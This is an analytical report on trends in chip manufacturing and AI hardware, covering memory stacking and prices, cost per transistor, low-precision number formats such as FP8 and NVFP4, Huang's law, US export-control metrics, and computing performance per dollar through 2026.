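Adding layers of cells has contributed more. Samsung introduced flash with 24 layers in 2013, and by 2022 Micron was making 232, a doubling every 2.8 years. The manufacturer deposits many layers and then etches holes through all of them together, so it doesn't have to repeat the expensive lithography for every layer. Stacking also allowed manufacturers to return to larger, more reliable cells. One Micron package with 16 of these 232-layer dies has 5.3 trillion cells and stores 16 trillion bits, at three bits per cell. Each cell is a transistor, so the package has 25 times as many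 transistors as the B200, but they do no arithmetic.

Stacking also gets harder with more layers, because deep holes are hard to etch evenly. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, the Japanese manufacturer Kioxia presented a design that bonds separately made wafers to go beyond 1,000 layers. *2026 IEEE Symposium on VLSI Technology Images and Captions* also lists a Samsung paper on vertically stacked DRAM. If Samsung or a rival can make stacked DRAM cells cheaply, DRAM might get a second period of fast growth, as flash did.

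High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the DRAM in AI chips, is a different kind of stack, in which manufacturers finish each die before stacking it on others. This puts more bits next to the processor but doesn't produce more bits per wafer, so it doesn't lower the cost per bit.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory of Nvidia's fastest GPU in each year grew by 29.8 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 2.7 years. The price of those GPUs rose by 22.7 percent a year, so memory per dollar of GPU price grew by only 5.8 percent a year, doubling every 12 years. That price includes the processor, so this is not a measure of the price of memory itself. Capacity also doesn't always increase from one generation to the next. Rubin has up to 288 gigabytes, the same as Blackwell Ultra, an improved B200 released in 2025.

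### The rise in memory prices since 2025

Memory prices began to rise in 2025. Reuters reported that Samsung charged $149 for a 32-gigabyte DRAM module in September and $239 in November, a rise of 60 percent. That two-month increase reversed nearly three years of price declines at the pace since 2010. Flash prices rose as well. In January 2026, *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) reported that customers could not get enough DRAM or flash and that chipmakers could not build capacity fast enough.

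AI demand has led data centres to buy more memory, much of it high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Micron has said needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. At that ratio, if manufacturers move a tenth of their wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, the supply of ordinary bits falls by 10 percent and the total by nearly 7 percent. New factories take years to build, and computer makers can't do without memory, so a modest shortfall can raise prices a great deal.

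Memory prices have risen before, notably between 2016 and 2018, and fell again when new capacity opened. This rise may end the same way. The 2025 shortage sharply reversed the growth in bits per dollar, but it did not reduce the number of bits per chip, because a wafer yields as many bits as it did before.

### Does the cost per transistor still fall?

Moore's 1965 article was about cost, and here the evidence is most disputed. Leaving defects aside,

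cost per transistor = cost per unit of wafer area / transistor density.

Each new node costs more per wafer, but for decades transistor density rose much faster than wafer cost, so transistors became cheaper. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimated in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) that the cost of making a transistor had fallen by 20 to 30 percent a year for half a century, halving every two to three years.

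Intel maintained in the mid-2010s that its cost per transistor was still falling. It told investors that its cost per square millimetre was rising faster at 14 and 10 nm than before, but that it had offset this by increasing density faster too. The consultant Handel Jones, who estimated costs for companies that buy from foundries, disagreed. In his figures, 100 million logic gates cost about $4 at 90 nm and $1.40 at 28 nm, then stopped getting cheaper at 20 nm. Milind Shah, an engineer at Google, likewise told a conference in 2023 that the cost per transistor had been flat since 28 nm.

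Both sides could have been right about their own costs, since Intel owned its factories, whereas Jones's figures include the foundry's profit. But Intel's case rested partly on forecasts for a 10 nm process that arrived years late, and spreading a cost reduction over several more years makes the annual reduction much smaller.

By a rough estimate, the wafer cost per transistor changed little between Nvidia's V100 and H100 GPUs. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University estimated that TSMC charged $3,984 for a wafer from the 12 nm family, $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm. With about 70,700 square millimetres per wafer, a billion transistors cost $2.20 at the density of the V100, $2.00 at that of the A100 and $2.40 at that of the H100. From the V100 to the H100, density rose 3.8-fold, but the wafer price rose 4.3-fold.

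These prices are all for 2020, when TSMC had already written off part of its 12 nm machinery and its 5 nm machinery was new. Nvidia probably paid more for V100 wafers in 2017, so the cost per transistor probably fell somewhat from one launch to the next, but TSMC has raised its prices since 2020. Neither correction looks large enough to produce a decline of 20 to 30 percent a year, which would have cut the cost by two-thirds or more over five years.

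The US government's price index for microprocessors hardly fell after the mid-2000s. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued that the index had become misleading because Intel had stopped cutting the prices of old models when it launched better ones, so an index that tracked each model's price missed most of the improvement. After adjusting for performance, they found that prices fell by more than 40 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. Flamm, by contrast, found that price declines for Intel's desktop processors and for memory chips had slowed markedly since the early 2000s.

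We can't determine the cost of a transistor from this disagreement, though, because a processor's price includes the seller's profit, and its performance depends on design as well as the number of transistors. Buyers can get more speed per dollar even if the cost per transistor doesn't change.

Wong and colleagues say that improvements in chip cost have "slowed to a crawl", and TSMC's density figures are consistent with this. N2 is about 15 percent denser than 3 nm, so the cost per transistor falls only if the wafer price rises by less than 15 percent. Press estimates of the increase range from 10 to 50 percent. A 10 percent increase would lower the cost per transistor by about 4 percent, and a 50 percent increase would raise it by about 30 percent.

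The cost trend also differs between parts of the same chip. *TSMC's 3nm Node*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that SRAM that doesn't shrink raises the cost of processors, because the same cache takes up the same area on a more expensive wafer. Logic transistors may still be getting slightly cheaper while SRAM transistors get more expensive.

On balance, the evidence suggests that cost per transistor fell quickly until about 28 nm, in the early 2010s, and has since been roughly flat for companies that buy from foundries. While shrinking transistors still cut their cost, customers got more for the same money when Nvidia used smaller transistors to fit more on a chip. But the B200 adds transistors with a second die, which takes as much wafer area as the first, so Nvidia has to pay its full cost.

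## How do number formats change the measured progress of AI chips?

From the V100 of 2017 to the H100 of 2022, the highest operation rate that Nvidia advertised for its AI chips rose 32-fold, from 125 trillion operations a second to about 4,000 trillion, while their transistor count rose 3.8-fold. The V100's figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the H100's is for 8-bit numbers and assumes that half the numbers in the model are zeros that the chip can skip. These two changes account for a factor of four, so the H100 does the same 16-bit work about eight times as fast as the V100.

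### Why fewer bits allow more operations

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale as a power of two, and a fraction that holds its digits. Number formats differ in how many bits they give to each part.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between neighbours just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10^38 | 0.0000001 |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3 × 10^38 | 0.001 |
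| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10^38 | 0.008 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.001 |
| FP8 (most common version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

TF32 and BF16, two formats designed for AI, keep the range of FP32 but store fewer significant digits. Despite its name, TF32 has only 19 bits. Chips also support integer formats such as INT8, which holds whole numbers from −128 to 127.

To multiply two numbers, a circuit multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. An FP32 number has 24 significant binary digits (the 23 in the table and a leading 1 that the chip doesn't store), so a simple multiplier forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-digit products. An FP16 number has 11, which gives 121 products, about a fifth as many. The area of real multipliers shrinks nearly in proportion. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, lists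 areas on a 45 nm process of 7,700 square micrometres for an FP32 multiplier and 1,640 for an FP16 multiplier, a ratio of 4.7.

Other parts of the chip shrink less when numbers have fewer bits. In Dally's figures, a 16-bit integer adder takes up half the area of a 32-bit one, and the wires and memory that a number needs also halve. The circuit that adds up the products doesn't shrink at all, because it uses a wider format to keep rounding errors from building up. This is probably why halving the bits on Nvidia's chips has usually doubled the operation rate instead of quadrupling it. The H100, for example, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second in FP16 and 2,000 trillion in FP8.

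### What accuracy is lost

FP4 can represent only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A 5 must be rounded to 4 or 6, an error of 20 percent, and 0.2 is rounded to zero.

Chips make better use of so few values by letting a block of numbers share a scale factor. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.3, the scale is 0.05 and the block can hold 0, 0.025, 0.05 and so on up to 0.3. A 0.01 in the same block is still rounded to zero, so one unusually large number can cause the small numbers in its block to be lost. The shared scale adds half a bit per number, bringing NVFP4 to 4.5 bits per number.

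Rounding does less harm when running a finished model than when training one, because training changes each number in many tiny steps that rounding can erase. In BF16, adding 0.001 to 1 gives 1, however often the computer repeats the addition. Developers therefore usually keep a master copy of the model in FP32 during training and use the narrow format only for the multiplications.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes two further remedies. The first mixes the numbers in a block before rounding, which spreads a large value over its neighbours. The mixing cancels out in the multiplication. The second, stochastic rounding, rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result right on average. For example, it turns 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into zero otherwise, whereas ordinary rounding always turns 0.1 into zero.

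### How far AI has moved to 8 and 4 bits

New formats have taken several years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined 837 notable AI models and could identify the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models about three years after their first use. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become the standard for training by around 2028. Four months later, Nvidia called FP8 training "now widely adopted". Nvidia has an interest in FP8 being widely adopted, but Epoch AI's sample may also lag behind practice, because leading developers now publish few details of how they train.

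Training in 4 bits is newer. Researchers judge it by comparing the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with the loss of the same model trained in a wider format. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the model) in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best features of several earlier methods. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extended the 4-bit format to parts of training that others had left in higher precision.

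| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion active at a time | 1 trillion | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
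| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.838% |

A gap of this size hardly shows in tests of what the model can do. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while its FP8 counterpart scored 62.62 percent. It did slightly better in mathematics and about three points worse in coding, though Nvidia suspects the coding gap is partly noise.

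None of these models trained entirely in 4 bits. In the 12-billion-parameter model, Nvidia kept 16 percent of the main layers in BF16, along with the attention calculations, which relate the tokens to one another. When Agrusa and colleagues trained every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then failed. The ranking of their methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so a short run can't show that a format is safe for a long one. Even so, Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it would train the two larger Nemotron 3 models in NVFP4.

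Developers outside Nvidia are also testing 4-bit training. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) covers Huawei's AI chips. Its experiments simulated 4-bit arithmetic on hardware that doesn't support it, so they measured accuracy but not speed.

Companies already use 4-bit formats to run models commercially. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their parameters in a 4-bit format, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit integers that November. A year later, Epoch AI was tracking the growth of the world's AI computing capacity in 8-bit operations.

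Narrower number formats speed up training much less than they raise a chip's peak rate. Nvidia's GB200 has a peak rate twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, and four times as high in FP4. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model on that hardware, FP8 made the run 1.33 times as fast and NVFP4 1.59 times. Work that a narrower format doesn't speed up limits the gain, just as the sequential part of a program limits the gain from adding cores. If FP8 doubles the speed of everything else, the 1.33-fold speed-up implies that such work takes up half of the BF16 training time. The NVFP4 result also implies about half, if FP4 makes the rest four times as fast. If half the time can't be shortened, no format could make this run more than twice as fast. The two estimates agree partly by luck, since the NVFP4 run processed larger batches and kept its last four layers in BF16.

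### Huang's law

In 2018 the magazine IEEE Spectrum named the rapid rise in the performance of Nvidia's GPUs "Huang's law", after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The best-known evidence for it is a graph in Dally's talk that shows the performance of a single chip rising a thousandfold in ten years. Dally divided the gain into four factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Number formats, from FP32 to 8 bits | 16 |
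| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 nm to 5 nm | 2.5 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 |

Complex instructions save energy. According to Dally's figures, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and its inputs, whatever the instruction does. A single FP16 multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is 20 times the energy used for the arithmetic. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, with the same overhead. Nvidia introduced circuits for such instructions, called Tensor Cores, in the V100.

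Structured sparsity lets a chip skip zeros and finish in half the time if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in a model are zero. Few models meet this condition by themselves, so a developer has to set half the numbers in a trained model to zero and usually train it further to recover the lost accuracy. Nvidia's specifications still list the doubled rate, which is easy to use by accident. Epoch AI states that the H100 is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32, but the rates in its table give a ratio of 30. The higher figure apparently includes sparsity.

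Dally credits the manufacturing process with a factor of only 2.5 in the thousandfold gain. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk, presents this as a sign that Moore's law matters much less than it did. But the split depends partly on how the gains are attributed. The K20X, the 2012 chip at the start of the graph, had 7.1 billion transistors. The H100 has 11 times as many, and Nvidia needed the extra transistors to add the Tensor Cores.

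### Recalculating the thousandfold gain

The vertical axis of Dally's graph counts INT8 operations, but the early chips had no fast INT8 arithmetic, so their points show FP32 or FP16 operations. The K20X performed 3.94 trillion FP32 operations a second. The H100 performs 4,000 trillion INT8 operations a second with sparsity, which is 1,015 times the K20X's figure.

Anyone who wants to correct for the change of format has to decide how much a bit should count. A general formula is

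weighted rate = operations per second × (bits per number)^k.

With k = 0, all operations count equally. With k = 1, the result is bit-operations per second, and an 8-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 32-bit one. With k = 2, it counts a sixteenth as much, which is roughly the ratio of the two multipliers' areas.

| What is counted, K20X to H100 | Gain | Doubling time over ten years |
|---|---|---|
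| Advertised operations, with sparsity | 1,015-fold | 1.0 years |
| Operations without sparsity (k = 0) | 508-fold | 1.1 years |
| Bit-operations, without sparsity (k = 1) | 127-fold | 1.4 years |
| Operations weighted by bits squared (k = 2) | 32-fold | 2.0 years |
| FP32 operations, without Tensor Cores | 17-fold | 2.4 years |

A customer whose model works as well in INT8 as in FP32 gets 508 times as many useful operations, so k = 0 is right for that customer. Number formats can't keep getting narrower, so a forecaster needs to know how much chips would have improved without that change. For the forecaster, the weight should match the speed a chip gains when its designers halve the number of bits.

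Halving the number of bits doubles the H100's speed, which supports the linear weight. But under a linear weight, going from 32 to 8 bits counts as a gain of four, while Dally counts it as 16, the square of four. His circuit areas also suggest a gain of more than four, since an 8-bit integer multiplier is 27 times smaller than an FP32 one. Nvidia's newer chips also depart from the linear pattern. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 of 2025 is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, which implies an exponent k of about 1.6.

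The linear weight is simple and fits most of Nvidia's published rates, but it probably removes too little of the gain from number formats. Excluding gains from formats and sparsity, the performance of these chips doubled every 1.4 to 2.0 years. The last row of the table understates progress for AI, because Tensor Cores now perform most of the computation.

Huang presented a newer version of the graph in 2024. It runs from 19 trillion FP16 operations a second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion sparse FP4 operations a second on the B200, a thousandfold gain in eight years and a doubling time of 0.8 years. Without sparsity, and with each FP4 operation counted as a quarter of an FP16 operation, the gain is 132-fold and the doubling time 1.1 years. Even this gain depends heavily on the starting point, because the P100 was the last of these chips without Tensor Cores. From the V100 to the B200,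 the FP16 rate rose 18-fold in seven years, doubling every 1.7 years. Half of the B200's rate comes from its second die, so the doubling time per die was 2.2 years.

### Growth within a single format

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid weights by tracking each number format separately. They collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025, using peak rather than measured performance. For each format, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance and calculated the doubling time from its slope. They also fitted a separate line to the fastest chips of each year.

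| Format | Growth per year, all chips | Doubling time, all chips | Doubling time, fastest chip each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 62.3% | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| FP16 with sparsity | 73% | 1.27 years | – |
| FP32 | 51.4% | 1.67 years | 1.5 years |
| FP64, chips with many FP64 units | 40.1% | 2.05 years | 2.0 years |
| FP64, chips with few FP64 units | 20.1% | 3.79 years | – |

FP64 matters for scientific simulation but hardly for AI, and Nvidia has been devoting less of its chips to it. The fastest FP64 chip in the data is the H100, released in 2022.

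Including sparsity shortens the measured FP16 doubling time by about two months, even though sparsity was a one-time doubling in 2020. Because the gain came late in the period, it raises every later point and makes the trend line steeper.

Before 2016, Nvidia's chips handled 16-bit numbers only at their FP32 speed, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use FP32 rates for those years. This is fair to a user who needs 16-bit results, but the FP16 series therefore includes a change of format. The FP32 series does too, because it counts TF32 as FP32. Over the 18 years, the peak FP16 rate rose from 0.35 trillion to 2,250 trillion operations a second, or 12.7 doublings. Native FP16 arithmetic accounted for one doubling, the introduction of Tensor Cores for two, and the addition of a second die for one. The other 8.7 doublings averaged 2.1 years each.

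In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Rahman (2024) found that FP16 performance grew 36 percent a year, which is a doubling about every 2.3 years. This is much slower than Del Sozzo's doubling time of 1.43 years, and two choices explain most of the difference.

Epoch AI's data cover more than 170 chips from many companies, including Google's TPUs, AMD's GPUs and Nvidia's gaming cards. A chip that hardly anyone uses counts as much in the trend as the H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues include only the product line used for most of the world's AI work.

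Epoch AI also treats Tensor Cores as a separate series, but not consistently. Its FP16 series lists the H100 at 130 trillion operations a second, rather than at its Tensor Core rate of 990 trillion, yet it lists the B200 at its Tensor Core rate of 2,200 trillion. The true trend for ordinary circuits is therefore probably slower than a doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the Tensor Core rate for every chip that has one, arguing that both kinds of circuit compete for the same silicon.

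The estimate of 1.43 years better describes what buyers of Nvidia's chips received, but a forecaster who extends it into the future has to assume that gains as large as the one from the Tensor Core will keep occurring. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), an earlier Epoch AI study, found that 16-bit arithmetic on matrix circuits like the Tensor Core was about eight times as fast as ordinary FP32 arithmetic on the same chip, across the chips that had them. At a doubling time of 2.3 years, an eightfold gain would take about seven years.

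Tracking a single format also has a drawback, because designers can abandon it. The B200 performs 4,500 trillion INT8 operations a second. In Epoch AI's table, its successor, Blackwell Ultra, performs only 160 trillion, because Nvidia used the chip space for other formats. Extending Dally's INT8 graph to 2025 would therefore have shown a 28-fold decline. Comparisons between companies also depend heavily on the format. By Del Sozzo's figures, AMD's fastest GPU of 2025 is 12 percent faster than Nvidia's in FP16 and 63 times as fast in FP64, but only a seventh as fast in FP32.

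### Total Processing Performance and export rules

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and regulators needed a limit that chipmakers couldn't avoid by changing the number format. They chose bit-operations per second, which the rules call Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bits per number.

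A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, which is why there is a factor of two. The rules exclude sparsity, and if a chip supports several formats, they use the format that gives the highest TPP.

| GPU | Format | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | FP16 | 125 | 2,000 |
| A100 (2020) | FP16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 (2022) and H200 (2024) | FP16 | 989 | 15,824 |
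| H20 (2023) | FP16 | 148 | 2,368 |
| B300 (2025) | FP4 | 14,000 | 56,000 |

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The A100 was just above the TPP limit. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and a 2023 revision banned those too.

The January 2025 version covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Lighter controls start at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20, which Nvidia designed for export, falls just short of both lighter thresholds, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

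Del Sozzo and colleagues used TPP to compare the best chip available in the United States, the B300, with the best that Nvidia could export, the H20. The B300's TPP was 23.6 times the H20's. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers abroad for a 25 percent fee, although the H200's TPP is more than three times the limit. That reduced the gap to 3.54-fold, because the B300 was now compared with the H200.

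That figure depends on the format as well. In FP16, the B300 is only 2.3 times as fast as the H200. The rest of the gap comes from the B300's unusually fast FP4 circuits, which help only with work that can be done in 4 bits.

As 4-bit AI improves, a fixed TPP limit becomes less strict. A chip just below a TPP limit of 4,800 can perform about 300 trillion FP16 operations a second, or about 1,200 trillion FP4 operations. If a developer can train nearly as good a model with either format, the FP4 chip offers up to four times the useful computing power at the same TPP. Regulators would have to lower the limit to keep its effect constant.

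### Two halvings left

Nvidia's headline format halved three times between 2012 and 2024, from 32 bits to 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits, which can represent four values, and then to 1 bit, which can represent two. If each halving doubles the operation rate, as it usually has, these two would quadruple it. Even if each raised the rate by a factor of 3.1, as on the B300, the total increase would be less than tenfold.

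A 1-bit format would need a third as much memory as NVFP4, rather than a quarter, because one 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers would bring it to 1.5 bits per number. The last steps down to 1 bit may also lose too much accuracy for most purposes, since training already fails when every layer uses 4 bits. Researchers at Microsoft have trained small models whose parameters take only the values −1, 0 and 1, but the data passing through those models still use 8 bits.

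Complex instructions can't raise efficiency much further either. By Dally's figures, overhead makes up only about 16 percent of the energy used by the H100's 8-bit matrix instructions, so removing all of it would let a chip do at most 1.2 times as much work for the same energy. Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity together account for a factor of 400 in Dally's thousandfold gain, and the first two can't contribute anything close to that again.

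Dally is nevertheless confident that Huang's law will continue. He hopes for models with more zeros, more efficient memory access and better use of the remaining bits. One of his proposals is to store the logarithm of each number. The worst rounding error of a 4-bit logarithmic format is 9 percent, compared with 13 percent for a similar floating-point format and 33 percent for 4-bit integers. Multiplying two numbers only requires adding their logarithms, and an 8-bit adder is about an eighth the size of an 8-bit multiplier. Adding two such numbers is harder because the chip first has to convert them back, which offsets some of the saving.

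Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the rates they measured will last, because many of the gains came from changes such as narrower number formats and second dies, which may soon bring smaller returns. Their caution is better supported, because Dally's remaining ideas could each bring a worthwhile gain, but he gives no estimate that would add up to another thousandfold.

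## How fast does computing improve per dollar, per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth?

A dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought, on average, about 2.5 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent at the start of 2023. Peak speed is the rate a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. Real programs run well below it, partly because memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed.

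### Price-performance up to 2021

In the quarter century before 2017, computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years. In 2017, AI Impacts checked whether this was still happening, using peak FP32 rates and launch prices from Wikipedia, mostly for Nvidia and AMD graphics cards. It found that over the previous decade, the best computing per dollar on sale had improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, a doubling time of 3.0 to 4.8 years.

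A second dataset used measured speeds from the benchmarking company Passmark, which lists the GPUs that offer the most speed per dollar at current prices. AI Impacts collected old copies of the list. The top entries appeared and disappeared, probably because of errors, so AI Impacts tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50. That figure doubled every 3.7 years, in the middle of the range calculated from peak rates. AI Impacts warned that it had checked for mistakes mainly when a result looked unbelievable, so any mistakes it missed probably make the results look more believable than they should.

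A later study by Epoch AI merged two databases into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72). For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used for notable machine-learning models, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the small sample made the interval wider (1.54 to 3.13).

Epoch AI suspected that the figure for chips used in machine learning partly reflected labs' growing budgets. If researchers bought mid-range cards in 2012 and the best available in 2020, the chips they used would have improved faster than chips in general. Epoch AI therefore preferred a doubling time of about 2.5 years. When it counted only the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years, close to the faster end of AI Impacts' range. AI Impacts had also tracked the best-value cards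 on sale, so some of the disagreement between the two groups came from which cards they counted.

Small samples also made estimates less reliable. A 2019 study by Asya Bergal found doubling times of 4.4 years for FP32, 3.0 years for FP16 and 1.8 years for FP16 with a combined multiply-and-add instruction. Epoch AI put little trust in the last figure because it was apparently based on only nine data points.

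### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

Those studies gave every GPU the same weight, however few people bought it. A newer analysis by Epoch AI weights 24 AI chips by their sales. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = total speed of all chips sold / total spending on them.

An exponential trend fitted to the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025 rises 49 percent a year, which is a doubling time of 1.7 years (90 percent interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 1.7 years, but it apparently repeats this analysis and so provides no evidence about chips sold in 2026.

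Growth was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100 percent a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The next table is calculated from Epoch AI's sales figures for individual chips. The GB200 and GB300 are the Blackwell products.

| Quarter | Spending, in 2025 dollars | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
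| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 |

Almost all the improvement came from the switch to Blackwell. The GB200 itself was hardly better value at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. Once most spending had moved to Blackwell, growth slowed again, to about 2 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

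The fitted trend is also steeper than the change from the first quarter to the last, because the first half of the series is nearly flat and the last few quarters are all high. From first quarter to last, the rise is 2.5-fold over two and three-quarter years, which is 40 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years. Twelve quarters with only one change of generation aren't enough to show which figure better predicts long-run growth.

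### How much each choice matters

Epoch AI measures speed in bit-operations per second, which favours the GB300 because its FP4 circuits are unusually fast. The GB300 provides 2.3 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the H100, but only about 1.5 times as much FP16 computing per dollar, less than the GB200's 1.8. Changing the GB300's speed alone to its FP16 rate lowers the fitted growth from 49 to about 40 percent a year and raises the doubling time to 2.1 years. None of the other choices has nearly as large an effect.

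Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for its best chips, so Epoch AI estimated what buyers paid from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. It lowered its estimate for the H100 from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but used a single price over time for each of the other chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices and left about a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis because they found no reliable price for them.

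Google and Amazon kept their AI chips during this period and rented them out instead of selling them, so Epoch AI priced the chips at what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners. That leaves out the large margin that Nvidia's customers pay. At that price, Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the scale in the table, two and a half times as much as the GB300, but an outside buyer would probably have had to pay more.

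This inflates the level much more than the growth rate. Counting only the five Nvidia product lines that Epoch AI lists separately lowers the average at the end of 2025 from 2.32 to 2.13, but growth is still 48 percent a year.

Adjusting for inflation adds a few percentage points to the annual growth in computing per dollar, because converting prices to 2025 dollars makes chips from 2023 look more expensive. Without the adjustment, growth was 45 percent a year.

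Weighting by spending means that export controls affect the average. The H20, Nvidia's export chip, offered about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. It accounted for more than a tenth of all spending in the first quarter of 2025, and without it that quarter's average would have been 9 percent higher. A shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's would also raise the average, even if no chip got better or cheaper. Including such shifts makes the average useful for forecasting how much computing power a budget will buy, but a poor measure of technical progress.

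Del Sozzo and colleagues come closer to measuring technical progress, because they fit a trend to Nvidia's data-centre GPUs without weighting by sales. From 2007 to 2025, FP16 speed per dollar grew by 40.8 percent a year, doubling every 2.0 years. Counting structured sparsity raises the growth rate to 49.7 percent. For the fastest GPU of each year, speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly, at about 38 percent a year, because prices rose so quickly. Adjusting these figures for inflation would add two or three percentage points.

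Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast their results with those of Baily and colleagues, who put the yearly fall in the cost of computing at about 24 percent. But if the price of a given speed falls by 24 percent, a dollar buys 1 / 0.76 = 1.32 times as much, a rise of 32 percent, close to the 31 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP32. The near match is partly luck, because the inputs differ a great deal. Baily and colleagues included gaming cards and left out Tensor Cores, and found speed growing 23 percent a year and prices falling 1 percent. Together, those changes raise speed per dollar by only 24 percent, so the reported 24 percent fall in cost may have been a rise in speed per dollar.

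| Chips | Years | Speed counted | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-value graphics cards | Decade to 2017 | FP32 peak | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Best-value graphics cards | To early 2017 | Passmark benchmark | 3.7 years |
| 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | FP32 peak | 2.46 years |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | FP32 peak | 2.07 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | FP16 peak | 2.0 years |
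| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 1.7 years |
| The same, with the GB300 at its FP16 rate | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 2.1 years |

A doubling time of about two years fits both the long-term and recent data for AI chips measured in a fixed 16-bit format. The 1.7-year figure also includes the GB300's fast 4-bit arithmetic.

### Rental prices in 2026

Many AI developers rent their chips by the hour, and in 2026 rents rose, though these trends suggest they should fall. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 suppliers and customers. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore bought 28 percent less computing on the same chip, which was by then more than three years old.

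SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and generated images and video, and to a shortage of new servers. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some operators delayed or dropped plans as a result. Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to fall sharply once Blackwell arrived.

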